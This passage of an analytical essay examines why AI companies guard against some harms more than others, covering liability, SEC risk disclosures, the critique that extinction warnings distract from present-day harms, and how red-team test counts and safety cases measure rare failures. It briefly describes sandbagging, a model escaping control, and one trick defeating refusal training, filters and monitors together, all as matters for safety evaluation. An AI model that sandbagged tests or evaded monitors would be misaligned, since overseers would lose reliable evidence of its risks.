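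Baker replies that "little" is too strong. A company that could lose everything has a large incentive to avoid the disaster, though a smaller one than society needs. His example is a company with a market value of $800 billion that would go bankrupt at $400 billion in damages, because much of its value is goodwill that would vanish in a crisis. If the disaster has a 1-in-10,000 chance of happening, preventing it is worth $500 million to society and $40 million to the company.

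The gap in what the company would spend is narrower, because the first precautions usually reduce risk the most. In Baker's model, each $20 million or so of safety spending cuts the remaining risk tenfold. The company would choose to spend $13.3 million, while society would want it to spend $35.2 million. The missing $22 million would still cut the remaining expected harm from about $109 million to $8.7 million. Baker invented the rate at which spending reduces risk, so these figures illustrate the argument and do not estimate any real company's shortfall.

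The valuation is also out of date. Common Dreams' *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts*, an opinion article from the autumn of 2026, cites a New York Times report that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares at a valuation near $2 trillion. If all that value were available to victims, the expected payment for the disaster in the table would rise from $0.4 billion to $1 billion, still well below the $2.5 billion for injuries. The company's wealthy shareholders would not make up the difference, because limited liability caps their losses at what they invested.

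Liability may also discourage companies from looking for dangers. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, argues that liability after the fact is inadequate for frontier AI and in some respects perverse, which is especially troubling because society relies on developers to discover and understand the risks. A developer that investigates a danger and releases the model anyway has produced evidence that a future plaintiff could use. The New York employers who paid for bias audits and then declined to post them may have had a similar worry. Ramakrishnan concludes that government or neutral experts need the power to check developers' work in advance. Other proposals would extend liability or, as Shavell (2005) considered in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, require companies to carry insurance.

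### What companies disclose to investors

Companies' securities filings offer an indirect test of the view that companies guard against harms they can be made to pay for. Companies registered with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial regulator, must disclose financially material risks and can face liability for misleading statements. If a harm can cost a company serious money through lawsuits, fines or lost revenue, the company should warn investors about it.

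Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*, compared these warnings with harms that had actually occurred. They gathered 9,001 AI incidents from three public databases, covering January 2016 to September 2026, and 18,229 filings from 328 companies that had built or used the systems involved. Two language models then sorted the incidents and the risks in the filings into the same 24 types. On samples of 100 incidents and 100 filing passages, the main model's labels closely matched a human coder's. (Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, was 0.92 for the incidents and 0.89 for the passages.)

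The researchers had filings from before and after 1,901 incidents, and checked whether each filing mentioned the type of risk involved. In November 2024, for example, Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die, and changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60–80%. Alphabet's filings from before and after these incidents disclosed the first type of risk but not the second.

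In half of the incidents, 950 of the 1,901, the company did not disclose that type of risk either before or after the incident. In 845 cases the company disclosed it both before and after. Companies added the risk type after the incident in 99 cases and dropped it in seven.

Companies disclosed the relevant risk type for 67% of system failures, which include errors, malfunctions and security breaches, but for only 2% of what Allmendinger and colleagues call social system harms, such as disinformation, damage to the news media and concentration of power. A faulty product can drive away its maker's customers and lead to recalls and court cases. Disinformation harms the public at large and seldom gives any one person a legal claim.

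The gap also appears within single companies, so differences between cautious and careless companies do not fully explain it. Alphabet had disclosed the risk type in advance for 66% of its system failures and none of its social system harms, and Microsoft for 60% and none. To estimate what disclosure would look like if companies listed risks without regard to the harms they caused, Allmendinger and colleagues randomly shuffled the risk types among each company's incidents in a given year. Prior disclosure in the shuffled data was 54% for system failures and 29% for social system harms, compared with 62% and 1% in the real data.

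Fraud helps separate the effect of being able to make a company pay from the effect of having visible victims. Scam victims are easy to identify and their losses are easy to count, yet companies did not disclose the risk type in 42% of fraud incidents. In most of these cases somebody else had misused the company's system, for example to run deepfake scam advertisements on Facebook. US law largely shields platforms from liability for what others post, so victims can rarely make the company pay.

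The measured gap shrinks as the risk categories get broader. With the 24 types, companies failed to disclose 98% of social system harms and 33% of system failures. The figures were 58% and 33% when Allmendinger and colleagues used seven broad groups, and 33% and 20% when they counted a warning about any AI harm. The broadest measures are too generous, because a warning about a chatbot's factual mistakes counts as a warning about damage to the news media. Still, companies failed to disclose a larger share of social system harms under all three measures, so the direction of the result is more secure than the 98% figure.

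### More warnings about discrimination

Companies have become much more likely to warn investors about some present-day harms. Allmendinger and colleagues looked at incidents of representational harm, which reinforces unjust hierarchies between social groups, as when an image generator produces demeaning stereotypes. Before 2024, companies failed to disclose the risk type in 85% of these incidents. Since then, they have failed to do so in 3% (2 of 62). The European Union's Digital Services Act began to apply to very large platforms in August 2023 and its AI Act entered into force a year later, so legal pressure might explain the change.

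The timing of disclosures fits another explanation better. Companies began to disclose many types of AI risk together after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. The share of companies in the study that disclosed any AI harm rose from 13% at the end of that year to 57% by the third quarter of 2026. Companies were rarely reacting to their own failures, since only 6% of the 972 times a company started to disclose a risk type came within a year of an incident of that type at the same company.

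Many of the new warnings are also vague. In a sample of 94 incidents that companies had disclosed both before and after, nearly half of the matches relied on general sentences, such as one in which Alphabet warned of risks "related to harmful content, inaccuracies". A single sentence like this can count as disclosure for several risk types. The drop from 85% to 3% is therefore weak evidence that companies now take more care to prevent discrimination. While companies were warning investors that bias could hurt the business, developers' own reports on new models gave the public less detail about bias tests in 2025 than in 2022.

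The increase did not extend to social system harms. Companies failed to disclose the risk type for 99% of them before 2024 and 96% afterwards.

Companies almost never reported an incident themselves, even when they had warned of the risk. Allmendinger and colleagues found company reports for 33 of the 1,901 incidents, or 1.7%. Takshashila Institution's *AI Safety is a Market Failure* (2025) suggests this is because a company that reveals a misuse of its product risks a lower valuation and attention from regulators, while competitors that keep quiet go unpunished. Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 that an attacker had used its models in an intrusion, and the article raises the question of whether the company would have had different incentives if its shares had been publicly traded.

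The study has large gaps. It covers only SEC-registered companies and so excludes OpenAI and Anthropic, although OpenAI was linked to more incidents than any registered company except Alphabet. The incident databases depend on press coverage. The data show what companies disclosed but not what the incidents cost them, so some undisclosed harms may have been expensive. Company size may also affect disclosure. Amazon had disclosed the relevant risk type before only 8 of its 150 incidents, possibly because no single incident matters much to investors in so large a company.

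Disclosing a risk is also different from reducing it. A company can warn investors about a defect for years without fixing it, or fix it without telling them. The two may still be connected. Allmendinger and colleagues cite research showing that injuries at US mines fell after operators had to include their safety records in financial filings. But in the AI cases, the clearest changes followed other kinds of pressure. Meta shut down face recognition on Facebook in November 2021, eight months after a court approved a $650 million privacy settlement. This timing fits the view that companies respond to harms they have to pay for, but it doesn't show what Meta would have done without the lawsuit.

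### Present-day harms with no one to claim for them

No AI catastrophe appears in the incident databases, so Allmendinger and colleagues could not test how companies treat one. Their results are still relevant because many of the harms they studied are, like a future catastrophe, hard to make a company pay for. Reporters have documented the spread of disinformation and the loss of readers at independent newspapers, yet companies mention these harms in their filings almost as rarely as the theory predicts they would mention a disaster that has not yet happened.

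Present-day harms differ in whether anyone can sue over them, which counts against the simple form of the common claim that companies attend to harms because they are present. An applicant who can show that a hiring tool rejected her because of her race has someone to sue and a loss to prove, but a country whose voters are less well informed than they were a decade ago has no one to sue and no loss to prove.

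Some forward-looking risks have entered the filings at the same time. One company in the study disclosed the risk type "cyberattacks and weapons" at the end of 2022, but 45% did by the third quarter of 2026. This increase fits the idea that companies disclose dangers that could hurt them, because Allmendinger and colleagues class these attacks among the risks that threaten a company directly. A company can tell investors that its network could be hacked even if it never has been. However, the category includes kinds of attacks that already happen, so the increase does not show that companies now warn of catastrophes.

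### The owners' own stake in avoiding disaster

The externality argument is weaker for disasters that would kill everyone. Unlike the owner of a polluting factory, who can live upwind of the smoke, AI developers could not escape such a disaster. They, their families and their investors would be among the victims, so they would seem to have a strong reason to prevent it.

A smaller disaster would hurt them too. The National Memo's *The Big Whine* describes a scenario in which an AI system destroys a bank's records or seizes a city's traffic lights. The article argues that lawsuits would surely bankrupt the company responsible and that its executives might face criminal charges. Damages beyond a company's assets add no further deterrence, but the threat of prison can still deter the people who run it. The leading developers published frontier safety frameworks before any law required them to,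 which gives this objection some support because it is hard to explain if they cared only about expected damages.

However, a person who shares in a risk still bears only a small part of it. Suppose releasing a model adds 0.1 percentage points to the chance that everyone dies. An executive who would accept $10,000 to run a one-in-a-thousand risk of death will favour the release if it brings her a $1 million bonus. Across eight billion people, the same added risk amounts to eight million expected deaths. Her fear of dying gives her a reason to be careful, but a far weaker one than if she had to account for all those deaths.

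Competition further weakens a company's reason to guard against disaster. Suppose four developers each create a 0.1% chance of disaster every year. If one of them withdraws, it gives up all its revenue and reduces the total chance only from about 0.4% to 0.3%. If its rivals take over its customers and hire its researchers, the total may hardly fall. Each company might therefore want all four to slow down but refuse to slow down alone. This helps explain why Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has called for collective rules and outside oversight, as The National reports.

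A company's spending commitments can also make it harder to slow down. According to Common Dreams, Anthropic has reportedly committed at least $518 billion to computing infrastructure over the coming decade, and it cannot cancel about 80% of that. A pause would stop or delay the revenue meant to pay for it.

Another reply is that investors give less weight to future losses than to present ones. At a discount rate of 10% a year, a dollar lost in 20 years counts as about 15 cents now, and an executive who plans to leave in five years may ignore it altogether. A disaster that prevented future generations from existing would harm people who cannot buy, sell or sue today. In a speech published by the Australian Treasury (2026), the minister Andrew Leigh calls such effects intergenerational externalities and gives them as one reason markets are likely to spend too little on preventing human extinction.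 Another is that safety from extinction is a global public good, because people benefit from it whether or not they helped to pay. Leigh makes the same criticism of governments, so moving these decisions from companies to governments would not automatically solve the problem.

Finally, people disagree widely about the odds of disaster. Amodei has put the chance that things go "really, really badly" at 25%, according to Common Dreams, while The National Memo calls extinction by AI much less likely than nuclear war. In the earlier example, a company that puts the yearly chance of a $5 trillion disaster at 0.1% expects to pay $400 million. A company that puts it at 0.001% expects to pay $4 million and will see little point in expensive precautions. The companies most willing to build a dangerous system may also be the ones that think a disaster is least likely.

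Hindustan Times' *You can’t trade your way through the AI apocalypse* observes that buyers and sellers of insurance do not know how to price AI threats, because the threats are new and the evidence is thin. More evidence would not solve this quickly. In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) explain that analysts have to think of a catastrophe before they can give it a probability, and nobody has thought of many of the possible ones. Analysts also tend to infer future risks only from past experience, which Carpenter and colleagues call the "Lucretius problem".

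Disagreement about the odds of harm calls for a different remedy than an externality does. Higher damages or a tax would make a company care more about a danger it already recognises. They would do little to change the behaviour of a company that believes the risk is close to zero, unless they also gave it a reason to find out whether it was wrong.

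## The view that talk of future risks draws effort from present harms

In the economic account, precautions against future risks are an expense that companies would rather avoid. Some critics of the AI industry think companies also benefit from talking about these risks, because warning of a disaster that may never happen costs little and draws attention away from people whom AI systems already harm. These critics reject the premise that companies handle present-day harms well.

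### The critics' case

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking for a pause of at least six months in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. More than 2,000 people signed it, including Elon Musk and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio. Three days later Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two colleagues replied on the website of Gebru's Distributed AI Research Institute. Their reply, DAIR (2023), lists harms that the letter left out, including the exploitation of workers, the spread of synthetic media and the concentration of power. They also thought that talk of "powerful digital minds" shifts responsibility from the companies to the machines. They wanted laws that would make developers disclose their training data and hold them responsible for what their products do. Margaret Mitchell, another of the four, said in Reuters' *AI experts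 disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* that ignoring active harms "is a privilege that some of us don't have".

Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, goes further and describes the warnings as a way to avoid regulation. Writing for AlgorithmWatch, a European organisation that investigates automated decision-making, he begins by comparing the AI industry to the tobacco industry. In December 1953, American cigarette executives met and decided to answer the evidence against smoking by asking for more research, and other industries copied them. He argues that AI executives talk up future dangers instead of casting doubt on present ones.

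Kayser-Bril's evidence is mostly about timing. In early 2023 European politicians were negotiating the AI Act with problems such as discrimination and deepfakes in mind, and the European Commission's 2021 documents on AI risk had not mentioned the collapse of society. In September 2023 the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, repeated an extinction warning that the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic had signed in May. Seconds later she praised the voluntary rules that AI companies had designed in the United States, and a few months later she pushed to weaken much of the AI Act. Kayser-Bril thinks executives probably noticed how well the extinction story worked and kept telling it, and he doubts that they planned this in a secret meeting.

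### Why future risks might suit a company

Future disasters have no victims yet, so nobody can sue a developer over them or contradict its account of them. The developer can choose which dangers its safety framework covers, run the tests itself and decide which results are acceptable.

Müller and Spielkamp, in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, another AlgorithmWatch publication, add that extinction doesn't threaten a company's profits. If AI stays under control, the profits continue, and if it doesn't, nobody will be alive to lose money. This argument leaves out disasters short of extinction, such as a cyberattack that bankrupts the developer but leaves the courts working.

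Warnings that AI could destroy humanity may also advertise the product by implying that it is very powerful. In Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026), Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, calls these warnings part of a "pattern of unsubstantiated claims of power". She thinks they draw attention away from environmental damage and the exploitation of workers.

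An article in The Wire Science argues that AI companies give up far less by pointing to a hypothetical threat than by addressing the harms they already cause. A developer that finds its model rejecting too many Black job applicants has to repair or withdraw a product that earns money, and has also created evidence for a lawsuit. If it finds that the model can't help anyone make a weapon, it can publish the result as good news. The contrast is weaker when tests show that the model could help someone make a weapon, because the developer may then have to delay the model or add safeguards, as several companies say they have done.

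Gebru connects the warnings to liability. In Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026), she says that Musk, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic market their systems as superintelligent while lobbying for self-regulation to avoid liability under existing laws.

The argument also requires staff, money and public attention to be limited enough that devoting more of them to future risks leaves less for present-day harms.

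### Doubts about cause and motive

In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) find most of this argument unsupported. (One of them works at the Future of Life Institute, which organised the pause letter.) They list four effects that critics attribute to talk of extinction: more hype and investment, more influence for executives, company statements that focus on the future, and bills that do the same. For each effect, they ask whether it happened, whether talk of extinction caused it, and whether it would distract from present-day harms.

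Funding for generative AI in 2023 was nearly eight times the 2022 level, but Swoboda and colleagues think the success of ChatGPT explains both the investment and the alarm about AI. Executives do have a lot of influence over policy, but executives in other industries had it long before anyone worried about AI. Companies also still respond to present embarrassments. In February 2024, for example, Google took a Gemini image feature offline after it produced biased and historically inaccurate pictures.

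Swoboda and colleagues also use the tobacco comparison, but against the critics. Tobacco and energy executives played down the dangers of their products, whereas a company that exaggerates a danger risks more regulation. Kayser-Bril sees the same contrast as proof that the AI industry has found a new strategy. Which of them is right depends on what kind of regulation the warnings produce. Voluntary rules that companies write for themselves constrain them little, and von der Leyen praised such rules in 2023. But California and the European Union have since passed laws that cover frontier developers, so if the warnings were meant to avoid regulation, they did not work for long.

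Some warnings also come from people who have left the industry. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". His accusation is hard to see as advertising by Anthropic. Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* replies that both enthusiasts and doomsayers proclaim how powerful the technology is, and that the press believes insiders of both kinds while labelling other critics "sceptics". On this view, a sincere warning can still help the companies.

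### What company researchers publish

If companies neglect present-day harms, their published research might show it. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) covers 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, produced by five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities. The researchers searched titles and abstracts for words such as "safety", "bias" and "testing", then used a language model to check the matches, which left 1,178 papers on safety and reliability.

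The language model put each of these papers into one of eight categories, such as alignment (making a model behave as people intend), ethics and bias, or risks from products already in use. Strauss and colleagues divided credit for joint papers, so a company with two of a paper's four authors received credit for half the paper.

The companies focused on alignment and testing, mostly before release. Strauss and colleagues conclude that only academics now pay attention to ethics and bias in these models. They also searched all the generative AI papers for subjects on which products in use can do serious damage, including medicine, finance, misinformation, persuasion and factual errors. The search found 67 company papers (4% of the companies' total) and 217 university papers (6%). Companies had published eight papers on misinformation, and universities 53. None of the papers on how AI influences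 behaviour covered addiction to chatbots or relationships with them, although the chatbot company Character.AI already faced lawsuits over teenagers' self-harm.

The 4% figure is a share of all the companies' papers on generative AI, most of which are not about safety, and the search terms did not include bias. Universities have no chatbot sales to protect, but their share was only two percentage points higher, so commercial motives can explain only part of the neglect.

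The categories also don't separate present-day harms from future risks. A paper on stopping a chatbot from insulting its users could count as alignment, and a new test for bias could count as testing, so the growth of alignment research is weak evidence that companies have moved staff from present-day harms to future risks. The classification would also be hard to repeat exactly, because Strauss and colleagues name three different OpenAI models as the classifier in different places.

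A count of papers leaves out research that companies don't publish. Strauss and colleagues think companies have good reason to withhold it, because records of how people use a product can reveal bias or manipulation, and publishing them would invite lawsuits and help competitors.

### Whether the warnings reduce public concern

Another version of the argument is that members of the public who hear about extinction may stop worrying about discrimination or job losses. Hoes and Gilardi tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 people, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

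Participants read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI's existential risks, its immediate risks or its benefits. A control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times to keep the tone the same across groups. The participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years and how large their impact would be.

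Headlines about existential risk raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in February and 0.25 in June. The table shows how the same headlines affected ratings of immediate risks, compared with no headlines. The p-value is the chance of a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted the p-values because they tested many hypotheses at once.

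| Rating of immediate risks | Experiment | Scale | Effect | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | February | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| Capability | June | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability | June | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | May | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | June | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact | May | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact | June | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

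Only one of the seven estimates fits the distraction argument. In May, people who had read about existential risk expected immediate risks to have a smaller impact, though the result just missed the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance. The larger June experiment did not replicate this result. Its estimate and unadjusted p-value (0.45) imply a 95% confidence interval from about −0.2 to +0.4, so a drop of 0.42 among Americans looks unlikely. Participants in every June group also thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones.

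These experiments are good evidence about what people think just after reading a few headlines, but much weaker evidence about company budgets. A participant can rate both kinds of risk nine out of ten, but an engineer who spends a week on weapons tests can't spend the same week on bias tests. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly says that the result counts against distraction in individuals but leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

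Public concern could still affect budgets indirectly if worried people complain to politicians or stop using a product. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that messages about extinction have not produced lasting public engagement, and that concern rises more when the subject is jobs, relationships or mental health. If they are right, a company could warn of extinction without facing much public pressure, even though the warnings don't make people forget present-day harms.

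### Resistance to rules on future risks

People who work on future risks reply that companies don't welcome limits aimed at those risks either. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a bill on catastrophic risks from the largest AI models. According to Swoboda and colleagues, he was concerned that the bill would burden the state's AI companies and could hinder innovation, and he objected that it left out smaller models. He also signed several bills on deepfakes and other fake content. If the distraction argument were right, we would expect politicians to take up the future risk and neglect the present one. But the veto is only indirect evidence about the companies, because the stated reasons were Newsom's and not theirs.

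In July 2024 *The Washington Post* reported that OpenAI whistleblowers had filed a complaint with the SEC alleging that the company's restrictive agreements kept employees from alerting regulators to safety risks. If true, the allegation is evidence against the idea that companies want as much alarm as possible, although a company might be more willing to warn about AI in general than to let its staff report a particular failure. Developers also appear to have retreated from their own commitments to pause, which suggests that they dislike limits meant to reduce future risks.

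Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, offers a different explanation of why executives warn of disaster and keep building. In February 2026, he said he believed that the head of each main AI company "wants to disarm" but can't do so alone, because investors would remove a chief executive who let competitors get ahead (Fortune, 2026). Executives in that position should support a binding rule that slows all of them equally, while those who use the warnings to avoid regulation should oppose it. Amodei's call for collective rules and outside oversight fits Russell's account, but Gebru says that Amodei and others are lobbying to police themselves. If she is right, the companies are not favouring one group of harms over the other, because self-regulation would free them from outside checks on both present harms and future risks.

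### Work that serves both purposes

Some precautions help with both groups of harms, which weakens the assumption that effort spent on one must be taken from the other. Strauss and colleagues propose that companies give vetted researchers and auditors access to records of how people use their models, with legal protection for companies that take part. Researchers could search these records for bias and for early signs that users were getting around safeguards against catastrophic misuse. The disclosure of training data that Gebru and her colleagues demanded in 2023 would help outsiders check whether a model was trained on the questions in a bias test or a virology exam.

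Not every safety practice addresses both present harms and future risks, and Swoboda and colleagues accept that there may be some trade-offs. Removing biased and toxic text from training data, for example, may do little about a model that escapes human control.

Müller and Spielkamp agree that work on present harms and work on future risks could in theory inform each other, but think longtermism prevents this. Longtermists hold that the effects of our actions on the far future should dominate our decisions. Suppose a trillion people could live in the future, and a project lowers the chance of extinction by one in a million. The project would save a million lives on average, so on this view it is better than a programme that is certain to save 100,000 people today. With enough future people in the calculation, lowering the risk of extinction takes priority over preventing almost any present-day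 harm, even when the one-in-a-million figure is a guess.

The calculation could explain the choices of a donor who accepts it. Müller and Spielkamp report that Open Philanthropy, a foundation with roots in effective altruism, has directed $336 million to AI safety research. The calculation explains less about companies, which earn nothing from people who may live in a thousand years. The size of the grants also does not show that the money would otherwise have gone to work on discrimination or labour conditions, since a donor worried about extinction might have spent it on preventing pandemics.

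## The view that the difference lies in what can be measured

On this view, precautions become well developed where people can measure the harm, even if nobody threatens to sue. Engineers who can measure a harm learn which fixes work, and a regulator can write the same measure into a rule. A company that worried equally about biased hiring and AI-assisted pandemics would still find bias easier to work on, because it can count biased decisions.

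### What an audit needs

An audit needs an outcome to count, a comparison group, a threshold and many repeated events. Hiring has all four. The employer selects or rejects each applicant, an auditor can compare women with men, the four-fifths rule supplies a threshold, and a large employer makes thousands of decisions a year. If the impact ratio rises from 0.6 to 0.85 after the vendor changes its tool, the employer has good evidence that the change helped.

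A catastrophe that has never happened leaves no incidents to measure, so developers test for dangerous capabilities instead. OpenAI's frontier safety framework, the *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025), makes measurability a condition for the company's firmest commitments. OpenAI closely tracks a capability only if the risk it poses is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or irreversible. A risk counts as measurable if OpenAI can build or adopt tests that closely track the potential for severe harm.

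Three areas met these criteria: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. Five other areas became "research categories", which don't have capability levels that trigger required safeguards. These include a model's ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction, and "sandbagging", in which a model does worse on a test than it would in real use. OpenAI's announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), described the three tracked areas as those with "mature evaluations".

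This is good but inconclusive evidence for the measurement view, because a single company made firmer commitments about the future risks it could test for. Measurability is only one of the five criteria, and OpenAI left out some capabilities because they cause no direct harm. A company might also call a risk hard to measure because it doesn't want a threshold. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI was preparing another version of the framework by August 2026.

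### Clean tests and rare failures

A developer can also measure how often a model gives harmful answers, but this becomes very difficult when they are rare. Suppose the model gives a harmful answer with probability *p* each time. The chance that *n* independent tests all come back clean is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. To find the 95% upper bound on *p*, set this chance equal to 0.05:

*p* = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/*n*</sup> ≈ 3/*n*.

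If a model passes n tests without a failure, its failure rate is below about 3/n, with 95% confidence. Statisticians call this the "rule of three", and the 3 is −ln 0.05 (2.996) rounded up. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) traces the rule to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand and applies it to AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 harmful requests. If a model refuses all 520, its failure rate is probably below 0.57%, or one in 174. To support a rate below one in a million, the developer would need about three million tests without a failure.

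The table gives Kaur's figures for the chance that an unsafe model would pass AdvBench by luck, and for the number of tests that would cut that chance to 5%. The last row uses the same formula.

| True rate of harmful answers | Chance of 520 clean tests | Tests needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59% | about 3,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 95% | about 30,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | about 300,000 |
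| 1 in 1,000,000 | 99.9% | about 3 million |

Kaur reviewed eight test sets, the largest of which had 2,100 prompts. She concludes that current benchmarks are adequate for common harms but far too small for rare, catastrophic ones. Rare failures still matter, because a model that answers 100 million prompts a day and fails on one in a million gives 100 harmful answers a day.

The rule of three also assumes that the tests are independent. Test writers often produce many variations on one template, and a model that refuses one will probably refuse the others. If the prompts come in families of ten and the model's responses within a family have a correlation of 0.1, then 520 prompts carry about as much information as 274 independent ones, which roughly doubles the upper bound, to about 1.1%.

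The tests must also resemble real use. Kaur compared the benchmarks AdvBench and HarmBench with 9,089 real queries to chatbots. The benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the users' queries. This comparison covers only ordinary use. Real attackers' prompts may look much more like the benchmarks, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of them.

Better statistics can reduce the number of tests needed. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) replaces the pass-or-fail result with a continuous risk score and extrapolates how the risk grows with the number of queries. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) estimates the chance that the next test will reveal a failure testers haven't seen before, so they can stop once this chance is low enough. Its guarantee covers inputs drawn in the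 same way as the test inputs, so it doesn't cover an attacker who invents a new method.

### What capability tests can establish

The rule of three applies to estimates of how often a model causes harm. In a dangerous-capability test, testers may need only a few good attempts to find out whether the model can do something at all.

Suppose a team of experts can get dangerous help from 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. They initially think a new model is as likely to be unsafe as safe. If their attempt fails, the probability that the model is unsafe drops from 50% to 10%. Kaur calculates that a benchmark meant to distinguish a 0.1% failure rate from a 0.05% one would need about 4,400 prompts without a failure to provide as much evidence. But if the experts can also get dangerous help from 85% of safe models, a failed attempt lowers the probability only to 40%.

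A developer can learn how good its testers are only by trying them on a model it knows has the capability. Kaur writes that laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report how often the tests succeed on them.

Estimating how much harm a capability will cause is harder than measuring the capability. OpenAI's lower threshold for biological weapons depends on whether a model gives a novice "meaningful" help in creating a known threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. Researchers can count how many laboratory steps a novice completes with the model's help, but they have no data on how many more attacks would result from those extra steps, so someone has to judge what counts as meaningful.

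*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) concludes that current AI tests generally cannot rule out a given harmful capability, and that most risk evaluations tend to underestimate the worst cases. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) finds no consensus on how to keep the tests valid as models change or how to infer real-world effects from them. Outsiders also have little say in developers' risk models, which describe how a capability would lead to harm. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored OpenAI at 25% for outside validation of its risk models because only OpenAI approves them.

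### Safety cases

When a developer can't run enough tests, it can combine the tests it has with reasoning about how the system works in a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular setting. The UK nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026).

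Suppose a model can help with an attack only if three safeguards all fail: its training to refuse, a filter on its answers and a monitor that alerts staff. The developer tests each safeguard 300 times without a failure, which puts each failure rate below about 1%. If the safeguards fail independently, the chance that all three fail is below about 1% × 1% × 1%, or one in a million. This takes 900 tests, whereas reaching the same bound by testing the three safeguards together would take about three million.

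But a single trick might defeat all three safeguards. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) describes a bound that doesn't assume they fail independently. With that bound, the same 900 tests support only the claim that the failure rate is below 3/900, or one in 300. To claim a lower rate, the developer has to argue for it, for example by explaining why an input that gets past the filter would not also get past the monitor. A safety case puts that assumption in writing so that critics can challenge it.

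Feakins and colleagues think AI developers have borrowed the term "safety case" but left out much of the method. In other industries, engineers begin a safety case at the design stage and maintain it until the system is retired. AI safety cases mostly address the decision to release a finished model, and tend to call it safe because tests found nothing wrong. Feakins and colleagues point out that an aircraft is safe to fly because of the engineering decisions behind it, not because the test planes didn't crash. They warn of "paper safety", in which the document merely approves a decision the company has already made. The risk of this is greater if the company's revenue depends on the release.

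OpenAI has moved some way towards the broader method. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), the company proposed requiring structured safety documents before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that they would be hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. By November it had introduced safety cases, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026).

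### Whether measurement or incentives come first

Environmental impact and hiring bias are both problems for the measurement view, because a good measure was evidently not enough to ensure disclosure. Developers can meter the electricity they use to train models, yet Reuel and colleagues found that they had largely stopped reporting their environmental impact. Few employers in New York published a bias audit, even though hiring meets all four conditions for one.

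Incentives also influence which harms become measurable. Software can now detect toxic text, such as insults and slurs, fairly well. In *Brainrot*, Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026) link this progress to early interest in the subject and major efforts to build datasets and benchmarks. Companies had a commercial reason to want such tests, because customers avoid a chatbot that insults them.

Chalkidis and Søgaard, of the University of Copenhagen, wanted to know why dependence on chatbots gets so much less attention than other harms. They searched technical documents from 2022 to 2025 on seven model families, including GPT, Gemini and Claude, and the titles and abstracts of papers at leading AI conferences. Developers considered discrimination and hate speech from the beginning, but gave little attention to addiction or "deskilling", the loss of skills that people stop practising. Of about 18,000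 conference papers in 2025, ten dealt with threats to users' thinking or mental health.

A keyword search can't show whether a developer did anything about a harm. This one counted even a bare mention, so discrimination can appear as a constant concern even though Reuel and colleagues found that detailed reporting on bias had declined.

*Brainrot* proposes five reasons why there is more work on toxicity than on dependence. Companies must comply with laws on discrimination and harmful content, and they want customers to feel comfortable. Toxic text is easier to identify than dependence. Researchers prefer problems on which they can make quick progress, and universities tend to follow the industry's lead. Chalkidis and Søgaard say that this list rests heavily on their own perception and that future work should test it. All five reasons predict the same pattern, so the pattern alone cannot establish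 which of them matters most.

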